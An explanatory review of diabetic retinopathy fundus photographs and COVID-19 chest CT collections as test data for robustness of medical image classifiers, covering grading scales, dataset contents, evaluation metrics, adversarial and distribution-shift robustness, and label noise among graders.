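# Diabetic retinopathy images and COVID-19 CT scans as tests of robustness in medical AI

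## What the images show and what robustness means

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. COVID-19 is a viral infection that can inflame the lungs. Doctors look for DR in colour photographs of the retina and for signs of COVID-19 in chest CT scans, and researchers have trained neural networks to do both. Because public image collections exist for both diseases, researchers often use them to test whether a diagnostic network still works when its images come from another hospital, are spoiled by blur or noise, or have been deliberately altered to cause a wrong diagnosis. Papers tend to use the word "robustness" for all three cases.

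### The retina and its five grades

A fundus image is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. The camera is in effect a low-power microscope with a flash, and it usually captures 30 to 50 degrees of the retina. An image of a healthy eye shows an orange field, a pale round optic disc where the nerve leaves the eye, blood vessels branching out from the disc, and the macula, which provides sharp central vision.

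Years of high blood sugar damage the retina's smallest blood vessels. The first visible sign is usually a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a red dot. Damaged vessels then leak blood, which shows as dot or blot haemorrhages, and fatty material, which settles as yellowish hard exudates. Pale, fluffy "cotton wool spots" may appear in the layer of nerve fibres. Later, the veins can swell in some places and narrow in others, like a string of beads, and abnormal small vessels can form within the retina. Finally, tissue starved of oxygen causes fragile new vessels to grow, which bleed easily into the gel that fills the eye.

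The international severity scale turns these lesions into grades. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, gives the criteria, which studies usually number from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Name | What the grader finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No DR | No lesions |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | Also haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots, but no sign of grade 3 |
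| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the 4 quadrants, or beaded veins in at least 2, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least 1 |
| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel or just in front of the retina |

Graders know the thresholds for grade 3 as the 4-2-1 rule, after the number of quadrants that each sign needs.

The scale is less consistent in practice than it looks in a table. An Oslo screening study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, allowed dot haemorrhages in grade 1, but Cleland's criteria allow only microaneurysms, so the same photograph could be grade 1 in the study and grade 2 under Cleland's criteria. National schemes also use the same label differently. R3 corresponds roughly to severe disease in Scotland but means proliferative disease in England.

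Many studies reduce the five grades to whether or not a patient has referable DR, meaning disease serious enough for a specialist. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* defines this as moderate DR or worse, macular oedema, or both. Graders score macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, separately. An ordinary fundus photograph is flat and cannot show thickness, so they look for hard exudates near the macula's centre. When only photographs are used, including macular oedema in the definition changes little, because exudates already put an eye in grade 2 (moderate DR).

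Whether an image is grade 1 or grade 2 can depend on a few small marks. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, observe that the regions that determine a diagnosis usually occupy only a few pixels. They warn that a defence which cleans up an image before classification may remove these regions.

### The chest in slices

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each point absorbs them. Radiologists measure this absorption, called attenuation, in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. The result is a stack of cross-sections, or slices, at right angles to the body's long axis. A chest X-ray is a single flat projection in which the ribs, heart and lungs overlap. Many robustness studies of COVID-19 used X-rays, so their results don't show how models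 perform on CT scans.

The number of slices in a CT scan depends on how far apart they are. In *Segmentation of Pulmonary Opacification in Chest CT Scans of COVID-19 Patients* (2020), scans with slices spaced 10 mm apart had 30 to 60 slices, and scans with 1 mm spacing had 150 to 300. Every slice was 512 by 512 pixels and 1 mm thick, so the widely spaced scans left out about nine tenths of the lung. The scans used for *Cov3d* (2022), a classifier that takes whole volumes as input, had between 1 and 1,201 slices.

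Public collections often contain ordinary image files rather than the scanner's original measurements. For the scans in *Enhanced detection of the presence and severity of COVID-19 from CT scans* (2023), the providers clipped all values to a window from −1,150 to 350 Hounsfield units and saved the slices as JPEGs. If they spread that window evenly over the 256 grey levels of a JPEG, each level covers about 6 Hounsfield units, and finer differences are lost before a study begins.

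The two most important CT signs of COVID-19 are ground-glass opacity and consolidation. Ground-glass opacity is a hazy brightening of the lung through which the vessels and airways remain at least partly visible. Consolidation is a brightening that hides them completely, because fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung's tiny air sacs. Neither term names a disease, and *Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging* (Bankier, 2024) attributes ground-glass opacity to any process that is too fine for the scanner to resolve and does not fully displace the air. Identifying it accurately requires slices of 1.5 mm or thinner, a scan taken at full inhalation, and a wide display window.

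Early in the pandemic, Simpson, Kay and colleagues (2020), in *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document*, described the typical COVID-19 scan as showing ground-glass patches, often rounded, in both lungs and towards their outer edges, with or without consolidation. *The radiological findings of COVID-19* gives published frequencies of 50 to 95% for ground-glass and 20 to 63% for consolidation. Timing explains some of this variation. Ground-glass peaked between days 6 and 13 of symptoms, but slightly more than half of patients had a clear CT in the first two days, so a scan can be correctly labelled positive without showing any abnormality.

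Telling COVID-19 apart from diseases that resemble it is harder. Simpson and colleagues state that influenza pneumonia and organizing pneumonia (a pattern of lung injury with many causes, including drugs) can be indistinguishable from COVID-19 on CT. *Radiological Findings in SARS-CoV-2 Viral Pneumonia Compared to Other Viral Pneumonias* describes scans from one patient with influenza A and another with a common-cold coronavirus that both scored 5 for suspected COVID-19, the same score as a confirmed case.

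In *Diagnostic performance of chest CT in differentiating COVID-19*, Elmokadem, Bayoumi and colleagues (2021) measured the overlap. They gave three experienced radiologists the scans of 80 patients with COVID-19 and 100 patients whose ground-glass had some other cause, such as another virus, bleeding, a drug reaction or fluid from heart failure. The radiologists wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 44, 33 and 55 of those 100 patients. The comparison was hard because every patient had ground-glass. A network that separates COVID-19 from healthy lungs has a much easier task. However, the study included only COVID-19 patients with visible findings, so it overstates how well radiologists detect the disease.

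### From pixels to a verdict

A neural network takes in an image as a grid of numbers. It processes them through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of adjustable weights, and outputs a score for each class, such as each DR grade. Training requires images with known labels. A loss function measures the gap between the scores and the correct label as a single number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of images to reduce it. Medical collections are small, so researchers seldom start from random weights. They usually take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, replace its final layer with one for the medical classes, and continue training. Such networks often take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A CT slice shrunk to that size keeps less than a fifth of its pixels, and a microaneurysm may disappear when a retinal image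 is shrunk to that size. With CT, researchers must also decide whether the network scores single slices or a whole scan.

The usual measures of performance all start from a table of counts. These are the results of the first radiologist in the study by Elmokadem and colleagues:

| | Called COVID-19 | Called something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 69 | 11 | 80 |
| Other cause | 44 | 56 | 100 |

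Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, here 69 of 80, or 86%. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the reader clears, here 56 of 100. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 125 of 180, or 69%.

Accuracy depends on the mix of patients. If the same radiologist, with the same sensitivity and specificity, worked in a clinic where one patient in ten had COVID-19, accuracy would drop to 59%, while a reader who never diagnosed COVID-19 would score 90%. A fall in accuracy between two hospitals may therefore have nothing to do with the images. Specificity also depends on which patients are used for comparison. Simpson and colleagues cite an early study in which six of seven radiologists reached 93 to 100% specificity against other viral pneumonias, but few of the comparison patients had influenza A. The COVID-19 cases in that study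 came from China, and most of the comparison cases came from one American institution.

A network produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random case with the disease scores higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Human readers can also have an AUC if they grade their suspicion, as a chest radiologist did in *Diagnostic performance of chest CT in screening patients with suspected COVID-19 infection*. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, but it also does not measure performance at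 the chosen threshold. If every score rises at a new hospital, the AUC can stay the same while more healthy people score above the old threshold and are sent to a specialist.

### Three meanings of robustness

In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found eight meanings of robustness, including tolerance of missing data and of wrong labels. Three of the eight concern changes to the image.

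Robustness under distribution shift means that performance holds on images from a different source than the training images, such as another hospital, scanner or population. Robustness to ordinary degradation means that performance holds when noise, blur, poor lighting or file compression spoils an image. Researchers usually test it by applying such effects to clean images at set strengths. These two categories can overlap. For example, switching to a cheaper camera with a softer lens changes the source of the images and also degrades them. Adversarial robustness means that performance holds when someone deliberately alters an image in a way chosen to make a particular model fail.

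The third meaning has a standard formal statement, which Dong and colleagues set out. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. An adversarial image is $\hat{x} = x + \delta$, where the added change $\delta$ satisfies

$$f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. (Other measures of distance are possible; this one is the most common.) The model's weakness at $x$ is then the worst-case loss over all changes within the budget:

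$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

A budget of 2/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 lets every pixel change by up to two grey levels. Another paper may give the same budget as 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the number can't be interpreted without its scale. In the CT window described above, two grey levels are about 12 Hounsfield units.

The maximum sets this kind of robustness apart, since tests on shifted or degraded images normally report an average. Nobody can try every permitted change, so an attack searches for a harmful one. The loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. The definition also keeps the label $y$ fixed, which assumes that a change within $\epsilon$ doesn't alter the correct diagnosis. That assumption is safe when $\epsilon$ is tiny, but with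 a large enough $\epsilon$ an attacker could erase a faint microaneurysm. Grade 0 would then be a fair description of the altered image but would still be counted as an error.

### Why one kind does not guarantee another

A DR network that withstands every change of up to two grey levels may still fail on images from a new camera, which may shift the colour of the whole picture by twenty levels, far outside that range. A network may also do well at five hospitals and still fail on a two-level change that no camera would ever produce.

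The broadest evidence comes from everyday photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, adversarial ones included, often carried over little or not at all to naturally different images. They took care to separate robustness from plain accuracy, because a better model tends to do better everywhere. From models without special defences they estimated the accuracy $\beta$ that one would expect on the shifted images, given a model's accuracy on the standard test, and defined effective robustness as the surplus:

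$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Models built to resist adversarial images had an average surplus of 6.7 percentage points on one set of near-identical video frames. But among models that shared a common design (ResNet50), those with the defence were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the one without it, so a user would have been better off with the undefended model.

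Resistance to adversarial changes and resistance to natural ones are partly related. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that greater resistance to adversarial changes provably brings greater resistance to random noise, and that it can serve as a proxy for resistance to some common corruptions. The argument fails when the natural change does not resemble the changes the adversary is allowed to make. Similarly, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial corruptions used in degradation tests predict robustness to natural corruptions much better than others.

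A defence against one kind of change can make a network less robust to another. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) links adversarial robustness to reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training images but aren't part of what the label describes. In a hospital, such a feature might be the mark of a particular scanner, and a network that relies on it will do worse on images from other scanners.

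## Choosing the data: why these two diseases, and what the public collections contain

Before researchers can show that a change to an image makes a network fail, they need a network that works and enough labelled images to train it. Hospitals rarely release patient images, so in practice researchers choose from a handful of collections that are free to download. Large sets of graded retinal photographs became available in 2015, and chest CT images of COVID-19 patients in the spring of 2020.

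### How diabetic retinopathy became a standard test

In 2015 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one on DR with photographs from EyePACS, an American eye-screening programme. TensorFlow's *diabetic retinopathy detection*, a catalogue page for users of Google's machine-learning software, lists 35,126 training images and another 53,576 for validation and testing. In their description of the competition, preserved in Academic Torrents' *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019), the organisers warned entrants about noise in the labels and about photographs that were out of focus, too dark or too bright. A major aim of the competition was to find algorithms that could cope with these problems.

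The retinopathy labels follow the five-grade international scale, which eye clinics already used. A researcher can therefore train a model on one hospital's photographs and test it on another's without inventing new classes, even if graders don't all apply the scale in the same way. The COVID-19 CT collections share no standard labels. Some have a yes-or-no label, and one has grades for how much of the lung is affected.

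In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported in *JAMA* that a neural network could detect referable DR about as well as ophthalmologists. They trained it on photographs from EyePACS and from eye hospitals in India, then tested it on other EyePACS photographs and on Messidor-2, a French collection. The result made DR an obvious subject for studying what could make an expert-level network fail. Google did not release the network, so later researchers have mostly attacked substitutes they trained themselves on the Kaggle images.

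Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system that could make a diagnostic decision without a doctor interpreting the image. Dong and colleagues mention this authorisation when they explain why attacks on medical networks matter. If no doctor reads the photograph, nobody can notice a wrong diagnosis. But the FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one model of camera, which removes much of the variation found in the Kaggle photographs. A Kaggle-trained network's failure on an unfamiliar camera is therefore poor evidence about how well IDx-DR works.

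### What the retinal collections contain

The Kaggle/EyePACS photographs are JPEG files that vary widely in size. According to an unofficial dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, they range from 640 by 480 pixels to 5,184 by 3,456. Some are inverted, and the organisers explained how to recognise these by the position of the macula or a notch at the edge of the image. Each file name combines a number, shared by both of a patient's eyes, with "left" or "right". Because a patient's two eyes tend to resemble each other, researchers can use this number to keep both in the training set or both in the test set. The competition supplied grades only for the 35,126 training images.

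APTOS 2019 is smaller and comes from one hospital network. The Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society (APTOS) put the images on Kaggle for a second competition, which drew 2,928 teams according to Albumentations' *APTOS 2019 Blindness Detection*. Technicians from the Aravind Eye Hospital took the photographs in rural parts of India, according to another Hugging Face card. APTOS's *Cross-Country Datasets* page describes a stock of more than 50,000 photographs, but the competition used only 3,662 labelled images for training and 1,928 for testing. Kaggle did not publish the test labels, so papers that report results on "APTOS 2019" normally split the 3,662 training images into their own training and test sets.

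Each of these images has a grade from a single clinician, according to the competition text in Academic Torrents' *APTOS 2019 diabetic retinopathy dataset*. Aravind provided images with multiple labels for a separate contest, APTOS's *Big Data DR Challenge*. But Kaggle entrants received only one grade per image, so they could not tell which images graders would disagree about. The files also have random codes for names, so a patient's two eyes cannot be matched.

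The training and test images also differ in file size. The training archive is 8.60 gigabytes, or about 2.3 megabytes per image, while the test archive is 1.61 gigabytes, or about 0.8 megabytes per image. The two sets must therefore differ in resolution, compression or content, which would make the competition itself a small test of distribution shift. Outsiders can't score it without the labels, however. Researchers should also say which copy of APTOS they used, because the one described on the second Hugging Face card has already been shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.

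Messidor-2 has 1,748 photographs from 874 examinations in France, with one photograph of each eye. It is too small to train a large network well, and researchers mostly use it as an external test. Rakhlin (2017), in *Diabetic Retinopathy detection through integration of Deep Learning classification framework*, trained on Kaggle images, then tested on withheld Kaggle images and on Messidor-2, an approach that later became common. Messidor-2 has more than one set of labels. Rakhlin used a reference standard that was available by early 2017. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), a DR classifier that draws on several collections, cites grades that Google's researchers posted on Kaggle in July 2018. Two papers can therefore report different accuracy on the same photographs simply because they used different labels.

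### Why COVID-19 CT followed

In early 2020 hospitals were short of the RT-PCR swab tests that detect the virus, and some used CT to decide who was probably infected. Yang, He and colleagues (2020) report in *COVID-CT-Dataset* that the first groups to train networks on COVID-19 scans could not share the scans for privacy reasons. Research still moved very quickly. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a review of COVID-19 studies on chest X-rays and CT, cites many CT papers from that year, including one about a system that its developers built and deployed in four weeks.

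A senior radiologist in Wuhan told Yang and colleagues that the resemblance between COVID-19 and other viral pneumonias hardly mattered during the outbreak, because nearly all viral pneumonia was then COVID-19. Outside the outbreak, CT is much less useful for diagnosing COVID-19. Classifying scans as COVID-19 or not therefore made most clinical sense for a short period, and today the task is mainly a benchmark.

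The SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset is a very convenient benchmark because anyone can download it in minutes and train a network on it with a single graphics card. Eduardo Soares and colleagues released it on Kaggle in 2020, and many papers call it the Soares dataset. It has 1,252 positive and 1,230 negative images from hospitals in São Paulo. Soares and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the images, tested it on the other 20%, and reported an F1 score of 97.31%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

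That score is suspiciously high. In the study by Elmokadem and colleagues, where every patient had ground-glass opacity, the first radiologist's results work out to an F1 of 71.5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the patients were different and the network judged single images while the radiologist judged patients. Still, the COVID-negative patients in São Paulo also had lung disease, so a gap of 26 points raises the possibility that the network was using something other than signs of COVID-19, or that the test images were too similar to the training images.

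A near-perfect baseline is attractive in a robustness study for a different reason, which is that accuracy can drop further. An attack that cuts a network's accuracy from 97% to almost zero looks more dramatic than one that starts from 70%, even if the underlying weakness is the same.

### What the CT collections contain

**The Soares dataset** contains 2,482 single CT slices, which its creators call "CT scans". The positive images come from 60 patients and the negative images from another 60, so each patient contributed about 21 slices on average. The hospitals withheld details of individual patients on ethical grounds, and the file names do not show which slices come from the same patient. *MEDNC* (2023), a paper that trained several networks on these images, reports that they are PNG files whose longest side ranges from 104 to 416 pixels. A full CT slice is 512 pixels wide, so even the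 largest image has lost either detail or part of the picture. *MEDNC* also counts 1,229 negatives instead of 1,230, so a paper that reports a total of 2,481 images may still have used this dataset.

There is a larger release under a similar name. Almeida Soares, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *A large multiclass dataset of CT scans for COVID-19 identification*, describe 4,173 images from 210 patients at two named São Paulo hospitals. RT-PCR tests had confirmed the infection in all 80 COVID-19 patients. The data page, *A large dataset of real patients CT scans for COVID-19 identification* (2020), divides the images into three classes:

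| Class | Images | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 2,168 | 27 |
| Other lung disease | 1,247 | 16 |
| Healthy | 758 | 15 |

The healthy class is new, and it lets researchers check whether a network detects COVID-19 or just any abnormal lung. Patients with COVID-19 have nearly twice as many images on average as healthy ones, so each counts nearly twice as much when a study reports accuracy per image. The name "the SARS-CoV-2 CT dataset" could refer to either release, and the number of images is the quickest way to tell which one a paper used.

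Yang and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by building the COVID-CT dataset from images in published research. They went through 760 preprints posted between January and March 2020, extracted the figures from the PDF files, and read the captions to decide which CT images showed COVID-19. This gave them 349 positive images from 216 patients. The negative images came from other sources, including a lung cancer collection, two teaching sites and published articles. The paper gives two totals for the negatives, 397 in the introduction and 463 in both the abstract and the table of sources. Later users usually worked with 397, which makes 746 images in all. *Targeted Self Supervision for Classification on a Small COVID-19 CT Scan Dataset* (2020), for example, trained on 543 of these and tested on the other 203.

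A CT scan reproduced in a paper loses its Hounsfield values, some of its grey levels and some of its resolution. The COVID-19-positive images range from 153 to 1,853 pixels in height. Each slice was also chosen to illustrate a finding, so the faint or normal-looking slices that make up much of a real scan are largely missing. When critics raised these objections, the radiologist in Wuhan replied that an experienced reader can diagnose COVID-19 even from a smartphone photo of a scan. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a neural network can do the same.

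Yang and colleagues tested this by training the same networks on different sets of positive images and evaluating them on original hospital CT slices. With 118 original slices as the positive training set, one network, DenseNet-169, reached 69.8% accuracy. With 118 images taken from papers it reached 57.8%, and with all 349 it reached 79.5%. The damaged images from papers were less useful individually, but using more of them made up for this. One weakness of the test is that all 173 of its positive slices came from only four patients.

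The design of that experiment is worth copying because it used images from papers only for training. *Targeted Self Supervision* instead took its 203 test images from the collection itself, so its result measures performance on figures from papers rather than on the scans a hospital would send to a diagnostic network.

**COVIDx CT.** This is a family of collections that a research project called COVID-Net assembled from other groups' data. It has grown with each version, and two papers with "COVIDx CT" in the title may have used very different images. *COVID-Net CT-2* (2021) gives the figures for the first two generations, and *COVIDx CT-3* (2022) for the third:

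| Version | Slices | Patients | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx CT | not given in either paper's summary | 1,489 | China |
| COVIDx CT-2A | 194,922 | 3,745 | Several countries |
| COVIDx CT-2B | 201,103 | 4,501 | Several countries |
| COVIDx CT-3 | 431,205 | 6,068 | At least 17 countries |

The slices are PNG files labelled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19, and a table lists each slice's patient and original source. Version 2B adds patients whose diagnosis is less certain, but only to the training set, so results on the 2A and 2B test sets are comparable. The project added scans from outside China because signs of COVID-19 in Chinese patients might not match those seen elsewhere. Its developers found that the third version was still badly unbalanced between countries and between classes. If most of the COVID-19 images come from one country and most of the normal images from another, a network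 can do well by recognising the country.

*MosMedData* (Morozov, Andreychenko and colleagues, 2020) released 1,110 chest scans made in Moscow between 1 March and 25 April 2020. Each person has only one scan, which rules out the most common way of putting the same patient in both training and test sets. The files are in NIfTI, a research format that stores a whole volume and keeps the Hounsfield values. To save space, Morozov and colleagues kept only every tenth slice. *CT-based COVID-19 Triage* (2020), which trained its models on these scans, reports that the remaining slices are 8 mm apart and that all the scans came from one scanner model.

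The labels describe how much of the lung is affected:

| Label | What it means | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| CT-0 | No sign of pneumonia | 254 |
| CT-1 | Up to 25% of the lung | 684 |
| CT-2 | 25 to 50% | 125 |
| CT-3 | 50 to 75% | 45 |
| CT-4 | 75% or more | 2 |

Many studies merge CT-1 to CT-4 into "COVID-19" and treat CT-0 as "healthy", but the labels do not quite support this. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) points out that CT-0 can include infected patients whose lungs looked clear. The definition of CT-1 also admits patients with typical symptoms and a likely exposure but no signs on the scan. A network that classifies such a patient as healthy may be correct about the image. The top class, CT-4, has only two scans, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Fifty scans have outlines of the affected areas, so researchers can check whether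 a network uses the lesions to classify them. The licence forbids sharing modified versions of the scans, which may be a problem for anyone who wants to publish adversarial images made from them.

### How often researchers use these data

Papers on adversarial attacks often describe DR photographs and COVID-19 CT as common test data. The evidence supports this for retinal photographs but much less for COVID-19 CT.

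In the survey that people cite most readily, *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2021) searched a publication database and found 103 papers on adversarial attacks in medicine. They report that most researchers used MRI, X-rays or dermoscopy (close-up photographs of the skin), because most free medical datasets contain these kinds of image. They add that CT and retinal images were also "widely examined", but papers citing the survey tend to omit this. For example, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, repeat only the finding about MRI, X-rays and dermoscopy.

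A more recent list gives a different order. Dong and colleagues tabulate 58 studies of attacks on medical networks published from 2018 to 2024, with the kinds of image each one used. Many used several kinds, so the counts add up to more than 58:

| Kind of image | Studies |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 31 |
| Retinal photograph | 19 |
| Dermoscopy | 17 |
| CT | 15 |
| MRI | 11 |

Retinal photographs come second, and MRI comes behind CT, although Apostolidis and Papakostas put it among the leaders. Only four of the 58 studies used both CT and retinal photographs. The list gives kinds of image, not diseases, so at most four studies paired DR with COVID-19. Some of the retinal studies were about outlining structures in the eye, and one of the CT studies dates from 2019, before there were any COVID-19 scans.

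Work on COVID-19 CT in particular looks sparse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Diagnosis*, say that few studies had examined the adversarial robustness of COVID-19 CT models. They had an interest in saying so, since they were presenting a defence for these models, but other lists support the claim. Of the ten attack studies that Ashraf and colleagues tabulate, two used CT, and both were about COVID-19 and also used X-rays. Citations in this literature can also be unreliable. For example, Xiang and colleagues tested on the Soares dataset and MosMedData but credited each to the other's creators.

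Researchers still actively use DR images. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) reviews deep learning for DR screening, and *Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (2026) surveys the field by its data and cites the 2015 Kaggle competition. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) covers grading across collections and cites both Kaggle and Messidor. Some new work uses retinal images without focusing on DR. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses X-rays of children with pneumonia and RFMiD, a collection of 3,200 retinal photographs taken with three cameras and covering 46 conditions.

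There is less recent evidence for COVID-19 CT. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) cites several COVID-19 classifiers and a large COVID-19 scan database, which suggests that robustness researchers still work with such scans. But the paper is about whole volumes, and there is little sign that the small single-slice collections of 2020 are still a standard choice. Researchers can justify using them in a new study to compare its results with older ones, but not on the grounds that they are the field's current default.

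### What each collection can and cannot test

What an adversarial test shows depends on the file format. In a PNG or JPEG slice, the attacker changes grey levels that have already been clipped and rounded, in an image that may also have been shrunk. The result shows how a network responds to altered picture files, but an attacker inside a hospital would have to alter the scanner's data before these steps. Of the CT collections here, only MosMedData lets a researcher start from Hounsfield values. Xiang and colleagues used these values to produce two versions of each scan, one with the grey scale set for the lungs and one with it set for the soft tissue between them. Both versions show the same patients and anatomy, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the display setting.

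How well a collection suits tests of distribution shift depends on whether its images come from one place or several, and whether the sources are labelled. Tests on degraded images need photographs that start out sharp. Kaggle/EyePACS is a problem for these tests because it contains photographs that were already blurred before any blur was added.

| Collection | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|
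| Kaggle/EyePACS | Attacks on five-grade networks, with many images and both eyes of a patient kept together | The effect of a known amount of blur or bad exposure, unless someone first removes the poor photographs |
| APTOS 2019 | Whether a network trained on American photographs works on Indian ones | Accuracy per patient, or agreement between graders |
| Messidor-2 | Performance on French photographs, if the paper names the set of labels | Training methods that need many images |
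| Soares, 2,482 images | Quick comparisons of attacks on single slices | Diagnosis of new patients, or of patients outside São Paulo |
| Soares, 4,173 images | Whether a network confuses COVID-19 with other lung disease | Other hospitals or countries |
| COVID-CT | Whether poor-quality images are still useful for training | Accuracy in a hospital, if the test images also come from papers |
| COVIDx CT | Change of country, if the researcher holds out whole sources | The effect of country alone, because the mix of diagnoses changes with it |
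| MosMedData | Whole-scan networks, changes of grey scale, and severity up to CT-3 | COVID-19 against other pneumonias, or a change of scanner |

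## Checking labels, image sources and patient overlap

A robustness test compares a network's accuracy before and after the images are changed. Both numbers mean little if many labels are wrong, if the positive and negative images come from different sources, or if the training and test sets include the same patients. Researchers can check for all three problems before training.

### How far DR graders disagree

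*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured disagreement among experts. Later papers usually cite the 2018 journal version. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs from EyePACS clinics, then discussed each photograph they disagreed on until all three agreed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately. Of the 1,958 photographs, 1,813 were clear enough to grade fully.

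Working alone, each specialist caught only 74 to 82% of the eyes that had moderate DR or worse according to the agreed grades. A majority vote of the three caught 88%, and they identified the remaining 12% only through discussion. False alarms were rare, with specificity above 99% for each specialist. These figures probably overstate the specialists' accuracy, because each had helped to set the agreed grades used to score them.

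Mild DR caused the most trouble. This is how often a majority of the three ophthalmologists gave the agreed grade:

| Agreed grade | Photographs | Ophthalmologists' majority gave the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| No DR | 1,475 | 1,432 (97%) |
| Mild | 125 | 38 (30%) |
| Moderate | 144 | 94 (65%) |
| Severe | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Proliferative | 16 | 13 (81%) |

Overall agreement was 89%, but only because four in five photographs showed no DR. The ophthalmologists' majority graded 84 photographs as mild, and only 38 of those were mild by consensus. If a researcher used the majority grades as the correct answers, a perfect network that always gave the consensus grade would score 45% on mild DR before anyone had attacked or blurred an image.

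Papers often summarise agreement with the quadratic-weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of photographs that received grade $i$ from one grader and grade $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each grader had used each grade as often as they did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the difference between grades, a two-grade error counts four times as much as a one-grade error. The individual ophthalmologists reached a high kappa of 0.80 to 0.84, but kappa gives little weight to confusion between neighbouring grades, including grades 1 and 2, where the distinction determines whether a patient sees a specialist.

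A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority grade and the consensus grade. In 69 cases the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms. In 39 the dispute was over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, and in 30 over whether it was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. Artefacts are especially harmful to a dataset because dust and lens marks recur in many images from the same camera. If graders mistake the same speck for a microaneurysm each time, a network can learn to associate that camera's photographs with disease.

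Poor test labels can also hide real differences between networks. When Krause and colleagues fed their network larger images, its AUC for mild or worse DR rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the agreed grades, but seemed to rise by about 0.01 at most when scored against the specialists' majority vote. Noisy labels could hide the benefit of a defence in the same way.

Careful grading doesn't have to cover a whole collection. The 1.67 million training photographs had ordinary grades. The specialists discussed only 3,737 others, which the researchers used to choose settings such as image size. A small team with a few hours of expert time should therefore spend it on the test images first.

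### Label errors and duplicates in Kaggle and APTOS

Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, repeat an estimate that 30 to 40% of the Kaggle/EyePACS labels are wrong. They credit it to the competition page and did not measure it themselves. But they did ask more than ten ophthalmologists to regrade Kaggle images, and they give the counts for a selection of them before and after:

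| Label | Original grades | Majority vote after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| No DR | 8,001 | 11,739 |
| Mild | 2,978 | 1,068 |
| Moderate | 6,866 | 3,359 |
| Severe | 1,142 | 429 |
| Proliferative | 888 | 190 |
| Another disease | not used | 3,036 |

The number of images with any grade of DR fell from 11,874 to 5,046. If the two columns cover nearly the same images (the totals differ by 54), about a third of the selection lost its DR diagnosis. This fits the 30 to 40% estimate but doesn't confirm it for the whole collection. Ju and colleagues kept only images with a single disease label, and 60% of their selection originally had a DR grade, compared with 30% of the training photographs in the Google study.

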